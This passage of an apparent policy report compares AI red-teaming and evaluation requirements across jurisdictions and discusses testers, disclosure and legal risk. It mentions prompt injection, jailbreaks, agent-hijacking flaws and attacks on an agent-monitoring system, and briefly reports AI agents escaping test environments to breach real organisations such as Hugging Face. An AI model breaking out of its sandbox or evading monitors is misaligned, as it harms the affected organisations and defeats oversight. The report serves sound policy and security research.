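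The duty to report incidents is uncertain for similar reasons. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

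The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. A developer that attacks a model it already sells in the EU can't rely on Scannell's argument, at least for that version. Regular tests of released models would therefore fall within the Act whichever side is right about the escapes.

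## What do the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries require?

Outside the EU, governments mostly ask AI developers to publish safety plans, accept audits or give officials early access to their models. Unlike Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the main AI laws in the United States and Asia don't require developers to run adversarial tests on their own models. The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Some of these countries' rules could still lead to adversarial testing, depending on how companies and officials apply them.

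The United States came closest to Article 55 in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to give the government their results from "relevant AI red-team testing". Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the order as imposing both testing and reporting requirements. Read strictly, the order required only reporting, so a developer that had run no tests would have had little to report. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

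### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention adversarial testing or red teaming.

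Such a benchmark measures how well a model attacks other systems, not how well it resists attack. A model that can break into a hospital's network would score highly whether or not a criminal could jailbreak it into doing so. Officials need to measure both the model's ability to attack and its resistance to attack to judge the danger, because a harmful ability matters more when the safeguards are weak.

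The order also sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners. The figure in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice, but the American figure is a maximum.

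Officials could spend the 30 days trying to break the model's safeguards, but the order doesn't require them to or specify what should happen if they find a serious weakness. It also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could therefore release the model even after being told of a serious weakness.

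The framework itself might contain more detail, but the government has kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies had finished it by their August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 9 September, advocates for public-interest AI policy asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A day later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished.

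Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on them. That reason hardly applies to the rules on who gets access and what kinds of tests they run. Without seeing those rules, a bank that hears the government has reviewed a model can't tell whether anyone tried to jailbreak it.

Voluntary government testing can find serious flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take control of the agent's computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but the testers had depended on its cooperation.

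### AI that the Pentagon uses or buys

The US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, sets binding rules on AI security for the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War). Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a cybersecurity policy for its AI, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The department also had to report on threats and security measures by 31 August.

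The policy has to address "adversarial prompt injection", jailbreaks, data leakage and tampering with models, as Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains. This list is more specific about attacks on language models than Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. But requiring the department to protect a system against an attack doesn't quite require it to test the system with that attack. The department could respond to prompt injection with filters and staff training without ever checking whether a hostile email gets through.

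Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) calls for a framework on cybersecurity and physical security for the AI that the US Defense Department buys. In *CMMC for AI*, the lawyer Matthew Ferraro describes it as an important first and names it after CMMC, the department's existing security certification for contractors. The requirements must take account of costs and benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

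Procurement could be the quickest way to make adversarial testing compulsory in the United States, because the department could write it into the framework as a condition of sale without Congress having to pass a general AI law. Other customers might benefit too, since a supplier is unlikely to maintain a weaker version of its product just for them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows down the Defense Department's use of AI. Lawfare warns that the department may therefore apply a separate framework for assessing AI less strictly than the act's wording suggests, but describes the Pentagon and Congress as largely agreeing on the cybersecurity of AI.

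### NIST's profiles and overlays

NIST has been writing guidance that could supply the missing detail. Its *Cyber AI Profile*, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Like the framework, it lists results to aim for and lets organisations choose their own tests.

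A second project adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as an assistant, a single agent or several agents working together. NIST calls these adaptations "overlays" and described the plan in a concept paper in August 2025. The catalogue already contains controls for penetration tests and red-team exercises, including one that FedRAMP applies to cloud services. An overlay for an email assistant could specify, for instance, that red-team testers must put hostile messages in its inbox as well as attack its servers.

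Companies can ignore both documents unless a contract refers to them, but federal agencies already have to apply controls from the catalogue to their own systems. An overlay could affect agencies well before it affects anyone else, although they would still decide which controls suit each system.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

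The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has four layers. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check these controls. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

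The quoted commitments don't include adversarial testing, but an outside evaluator might well use it, because the best way to find out whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent is to have an agent misbehave. A less ambitious evaluator could instead read the company's policies, interview its engineers and review a sample of the monitor's alerts.

The phrase "as intended" also gives the company a lot of discretion. If it designed a filter to catch only jailbreaks in English, the filter is operating as intended when it lets through one in Arabic. An evaluator could accurately report that the filter operates as intended without telling the board about this weakness. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies plan to meet to agree on standards, and the accord suggests that "it may make sense" to turn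 its steps into law later.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

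Under SB 53, the framework must describe the developer's approach to a list of subjects, including "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". The law doesn't mention adversarial testing, and the developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to arrange one. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outsiders were involved. A buyer can learn from the summary whether anyone independent looked at the model, but not necessarily how many attacks they tried or how many worked.

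The strongest part of SB 53 is its requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders attack every new model for four weeks, skipping the attack breaks the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer that promises less has less to comply with, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

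New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". This would have helped outsiders check the attack success rates that developers report. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law instead requires developers to publish a framework, much as California does. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

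Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can include adversarial testing, but it usually means checking an organisation's practices against a set of criteria. If the criterion is the developer's own safety plan, an auditor can do much of the work by reviewing documents. An annual audit could also miss models that a developer releases and replaces between audits, unless the auditor reviews those models' test records.

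California legislators have also considered who should check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had private organisations certify AI against safety standards, and developers that earned a certificate would have received some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill would by itself have settled how hard an auditor must try to break a system.

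SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the developers of a few very large models. A company that builds an email assistant on another company's model has no testing duty under either law, even if the assistant can read every message its users receive.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The White House and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous".

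The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have contributed to the change but can't fully explain it, because Colorado had already postponed the original law once.

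The administration has also lobbied directly against a state bill, telling a Republican leader in Utah's senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which is much like California's law. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

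EPIC argues that only Congress, not a president or agency acting alone, can override state law. Congress has not yet done so. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

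Under that wording, a state probably couldn't make OpenAI hire outsiders to attack its models. It could still require tests of AI systems it buys for its own offices, because the bill doesn't restrict state procurement. It could also regulate companies that deploy AI systems, so a state testing mandate for email assistants might still be allowed.

In November 2026 Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed to make the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor would create disputes over which laws are stricter. Suppose the federal law required an annual audit, and a state required an adversarial test before each release but no audit. A court would have to decide whether the state's law is stricter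 or just different.

Technology companies want a single national rule because they have to follow all the state laws at once. Matt Schruers, an industry representative, said at a panel in December 2026 that conflicting requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair point about AI law in general, but it is weaker for SB 53, because most of that law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Schruers also said that lawmakers need to define what an AI audit measures before they require one, which is good advice for states too.

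### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, a pending bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would make government review of the most powerful models compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it and again after substantial changes. They would also have to share information about their safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

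The review would cover model abilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Like the June executive order, the bill is mainly about what a model can do, but the NSA would also see the developer's safety tests and could ask for better safeguards if those tests were poor.

Three House members have outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among the three, says it would also bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The sponsors are still writing the bill, and it is unclear from the announcement whether those outsiders would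 test the models by attacking them.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, but only those that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's sponsors were responding to a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that began during a test, so the bill might not cover another breach of the same kind. The EU's AI Act may similarly not cover testing before release. Representative Ted Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

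Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. At the December panel, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director didn't expect the president to sign one in that time.

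### The United Kingdom

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Under its ninth principle, developers "shall" make sure the models and systems they release "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". Its provisions on independent testers and on companies that deploy a system match those of the ETSI standard, which is based on the code.

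The code is voluntary. Like the standard, it calls for testing without specifying an attack, but the government's implementation guide includes red teaming among the methods a company can use.

Britain's AISI tests models by attacking them, usually with the developer's cooperation and often before release. In December 2025, it reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But these jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

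AISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release, so it depends on developers to submit models voluntarily. Developers get free testing by some of the best attackers available and can tell customers about it. The arrangement works as long as they expect to benefit. A company that feared a bad result could stop submitting its models, and the public might find out only by noticing that no report had appeared.

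The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. By autumn 2026, the government hadn't introduced a bill on frontier AI. British data-protection law already requires regular security testing, as the EU's does, and a CBEST test can include a bank's AI.

### China

China has binding rules that include numerical pass marks. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document on how to carry out the assessment, which a national standard has since replaced.

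The 2024 document requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. People then put a random sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything.

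These rules are much easier to enforce than Article 55, because an inspector can count the answers. But a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and an attacker who found one of those 100 questions could use it repeatedly. The provider also writes the question bank, so it can leave out attacks it expects to work.

The assessment's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. A question bank of this kind tests safety and political control more than security. For example, it wouldn't show whether a planted email could make an assistant forward its user's messages.

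In China, the provider can assess itself or hire an outside organisation, and it sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Officials can try the service before accepting the registration. This makes the process closer to a licence than anything in the United States, where the June executive order explicitly avoids one.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

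South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Developers of models above the government's computing threshold of 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and report the results to the science ministry. The law doesn't name adversarial testing. The government has promised at least a year without fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, so a large developer will probably care more about its reputation than the penalty.

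Japan combines a weak legal duty with detailed advice. Its 2025 law on promoting AI has no penalties for companies, but the country's AI Safety Institute has published a *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*. The guide explains how to form a team, choose attack scenarios, carry them out and plan repairs. It recommends red teaming before release and again once the system is in use. For legislators deciding what a testing mandate should contain, the guide is more informative than most of the binding laws.

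Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance. Its starter kit for testing applications built on language models, first published in 2025, covers hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and "vulnerability to adversarial prompts". It is for companies that build products, which most frontier-model laws don't cover. The Lyon company with the email assistant would find it more useful than SB 53.

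### All the main rules compared

In the table, "voluntary" means that no penalty follows directly from ignoring the instrument.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who must test | What they test | When | Independence | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Providers of the most capable models | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | No interval | Not specified | AI Office, on request |
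| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | From December 2027 for listed uses | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance against preset metrics; attacks not specified | Before sale | Providers usually assess themselves | Provider; authorities on request |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories | Models, and safeguards under "adversarial pressure" | Before release and after relevant changes | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office; at most a summary for the public |
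| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers and operators | Security; attacks not specified | Before release and deployment | Recommended | Operators, as a recommendation |
| EU DORA | Yes | Large financial institutions | Live systems, which may include AI | Normally every three years | Outsiders, or own testers with permission | Institution and authority |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Government agencies | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Government | Agencies; developers as appropriate |
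| US defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Yes, for the department | Depends on its policy and contracts | Protection against injection, jailbreaks and other threats | Policy due in June 2026 | Depends on its policy | Depends on its policy |
| NIST profile and overlays | Voluntary for companies | Organisations that adopt them | Security controls | Depends on the control | Depends on the control | The organisation |
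| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | Whether controls work "as intended" | No interval | Outside auditor or evaluator | Board committee |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Large frontier developers | What their own frameworks promise | Summary due by release | Developers disclose any use of outsiders | Public, in summary |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | What their own frameworks promise | Summary due by release | Developers disclose any use of outsiders | Public, in summary |
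| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Auditors of large developers | An audit; not necessarily attacks | Yearly | Required | At least the developer and auditor |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Developers and operators | Security; attacks not specified | Before release and deployment | Recommended | Operators, as a recommendation |
| UK AISI testing | Voluntary | AISI | Capabilities and safeguards, including jailbreaks | Often before release | Government | Developer; public in part |
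| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Providers of public services | Answers to test questions, with pass marks | Before launch | Provider or outside assessor | Cyberspace Administration |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Developers above 10^26 operations | Risks; attacks not specified | Throughout the system's life | Not specified | Science ministry |
| Japan's red-teaming guide | Voluntary | Developers and providers | Red teaming of AI systems | Before and after release | Own staff or outsiders | The organisation |
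| Singapore's starter kit | Voluntary | Companies that build applications | Four risks, including adversarial prompts | Before deployment | Not specified | The company |

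## Who should run the tests, and what harm can testing do?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires testing without specifying who carries it out. The choice of tester affects how much the test can find and how much of that people outside the company will learn. Testing can also do harm. In 2026, AI agents that should have stayed inside test environments broke into the systems of real organisations.

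### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Incentive | Conflict of interest | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | Usually everything, including unreleased versions | To fix flaws before customers or criminals find them | A bad result can delay a release that colleagues want | Constant, but the team may share the developer's blind spots |
| A hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | To do work that wins the next contract | The client pays and may control publication | Grows with demand if the firm can find skilled staff |
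| A government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to, unless a law gives it more | To protect the public and inform policy | It may go easy on developers to keep their cooperation | Can use secret intelligence, but has few staff |
| Outside researchers without a contract | The public product, or a model anyone can download | To publish, earn a bounty or warn users | They may exaggerate a flaw to get attention | Many people, each with little time or money |

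The developer's own team can start testing as soon as a new version is ready. But employees who attack AI systems often know little about law, ethics or other cultures, according to research that Majumdar and colleagues cite. Testing can also harm the testers psychologically, because they work with harmful material all day.

A hired firm brings in new people, but it wants the client to hire it again. Refusing payment removes only part of this problem. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, accepts no payment for its work with developers, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested how much the model could speed up AI research. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could then review and edit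 METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR published these terms with the result so that readers can take them into account.

Donations are another source of money. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments, raised over six months. Few evaluators can count on that much. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

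Outside evaluators often get too little access to the model, too little information about it and too little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). They point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and they propose standard categories of access. A rule could then name the category it requires, which would leave a developer less room to claim that a chat window is enough.

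A rule also has to specify what the outsiders do with their access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between checking a developer's own assessment and testing the model independently. For the email assistant in the earlier examples, an outsider could read the logs of the owner's 200 test tasks, or write new hostile emails and send them. Reading the logs takes less work and might reveal a faulty judge, but it can't reveal an attack that the owner never tried.

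Checking a developer's work can still lead to disagreement. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered, among other things, the danger that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

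Government institutes depend less on developers' money, but few can demand access. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it already knew how the system worked because OpenAI had given it early access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but found on further analysis that they could. A tester with a tighter deadline might have reported both flaws as harmless.

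Governments can also buy testing capacity. In February 2025, CAISI's predecessor chose the company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities. Scale AI benefits from that argument, but CAISI does have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

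Outside researchers, such as those who found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, have the least access, but most attackers have the same access. They can test a product that its owner would rather not have tested, and they have no contract to lose over a bad result. But they can't see unreleased models, so they usually find flaws after customers have started using the product.

### What followed the September pledges

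On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does, so a harsh report could cost it more than the evaluation fee.

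In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

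Anthropic's conditions for evaluators are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators doesn't meet the last condition. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, though Anthropic has offered to consider giving it more freedom later.

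Redactions can matter even when the company has no veto. In November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. He also pointed out that the project began before the pledge and is separate from it.

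Adversarial tests raise the same problem, since the best evidence of a jailbreak is the jailbreak itself. The problem is often easier to solve with these tests, because the evaluator can publish the details once the developer has fixed the flaw.

Security professionals disagree about how much six people can do. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, but Krell said those banks get whole teams. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

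A small team can find flaws. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But Krell is right that finding flaws takes far fewer people than showing that no serious ones remain.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

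In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat or talk to whomever they like. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and the evaluators do get unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which outside testers rarely see.

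One particularly restrictive term lets Apollo publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true statement that Apollo can't verify out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In the weeks after the pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, embedded evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

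### Legal risks for outside researchers

A researcher who attacks an AI product without a contract could be prosecuted. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who types a jailbreak into his own account is therefore probably not committing this crime, even if the provider bans jailbreaks. He is more likely to be prosecuted if the attack reaches another customer's files or takes control of the provider's computers, which is more likely in tests of agents than in tests of chatbots.

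Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the department can change this policy, and companies can still sue researchers. The policy covers research into security flaws, so it may not protect someone who investigates whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, passed in 1990, didn't include a defence for good-faith researchers. Portugal changed its law in December 2025 to protect those who meet certain conditions, such as causing no damage and reporting flaws promptly.

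Terms of service are a more common obstacle. A provider can suspend a researcher's account without going to court, and that may end the study.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, an AI company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that suspended researchers could appeal.

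Vetting would exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them, so an appeal route is probably worth having. A company's promise not to sue binds only that company. If a test of one company's agent reaches a mailbox hosted by another, the second company can still sue, and neither can stop a prosecutor. Full protection would require a change in the law. The EU's Code of Practice already limits legal action by its signatories, but only against evaluators who follow its rules.

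### Flaw disclosure and H.R. 9333

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the company, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Many software researchers allow 90 days. This works less well for AI, because a flaw may have no complete fix and may affect several companies' models. Waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, while publishing a universal jailbreak after 90 days could expose models whose developers were never told about it.

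*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed standard reports and a shared system for passing them to every affected developer. A U.S. House bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), would set up something similar. Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Republican and one other Democrat, according to its official record. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

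The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Ross offered, would require NIST to run a programme for the voluntary reporting of AI flaws. NIST would work with companies, universities and others on common definitions, ways to rate severity, and norms for when to publish a flaw. It would also arrange a national database, either new or adapted from an existing one. NIST would have to report to Congress within three years.

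The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw doesn't have to involve malice or cause harm. The definition would cover the planted email and the chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, so a researcher wouldn't have to decide whether a problem is a security issue before reporting it. But "implicit policy" is vague, and a developer could deny that it ever had such a policy.

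Ross's earlier bill, the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), would have updated NIST's existing vulnerability database to cover AI. The newer bill leaves open whether to update that database or build a separate one. Either database could help when many models share a flaw, if their developers check it.

Rep. Deborah Ross's office presents the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The substitute text also mentions universities, non-profits and civil-society groups, but it includes no safe harbour. A researcher who reported a flaw could therefore be giving the company evidence that he broke its terms. The bill also wouldn't require developers to test for flaws, report them or fix them.

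### Can test records be used against the company?

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant documents. A red-team report may show that a company knew about a weakness long before an attacker used it. If the company chose not to fix the weakness, the report could become a "smoking gun", as the security consultant Kip Boyle warned in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*.

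Companies therefore ask whether attorney-client privilege protects test records. Privilege keeps communications confidential when a client seeks legal advice. Boyle said that copying a lawyer into an email isn't enough, and the lawyer David Patariu advised companies to involve lawyers before the test begins. An engineering team that runs a test and claims privilege afterwards will look as if it is hiding the documents.

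Even involving lawyers early may not keep a report privileged. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. A testing mandate could make privilege harder to claim, because a company that must test by law can't easily argue that it tested only to get legal advice.

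Missing records can also hurt a company. Patariu expects regulators to ask what a company tested, what it found and what it did next. Good records, unlike a few scattered notes, are evidence that the company took reasonable care. A company is probably in the worst position if it has a clear report of a serious flaw and no record of any decision about it.

AI developers already face such lawsuits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". ITPro reports that he counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents.

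Fear of lawsuits may lead a company to order narrower tests or ask for vaguer reports. The company may also route reports through lawyers, in which case embedded evaluators may never see them. Anthropic, for example, keeps privileged documents from METR. Legislators could reduce this problem by barring plaintiffs from using a mandatory test report but letting them prove the underlying facts in other ways. American law similarly lets hospitals share reports of medical errors with patient-safety organisations without giving plaintiffs a new document to use. However, barring the reports would make it harder for someone harmed by a flaw to prove that the company knew about it.

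### The test accidents of 2026

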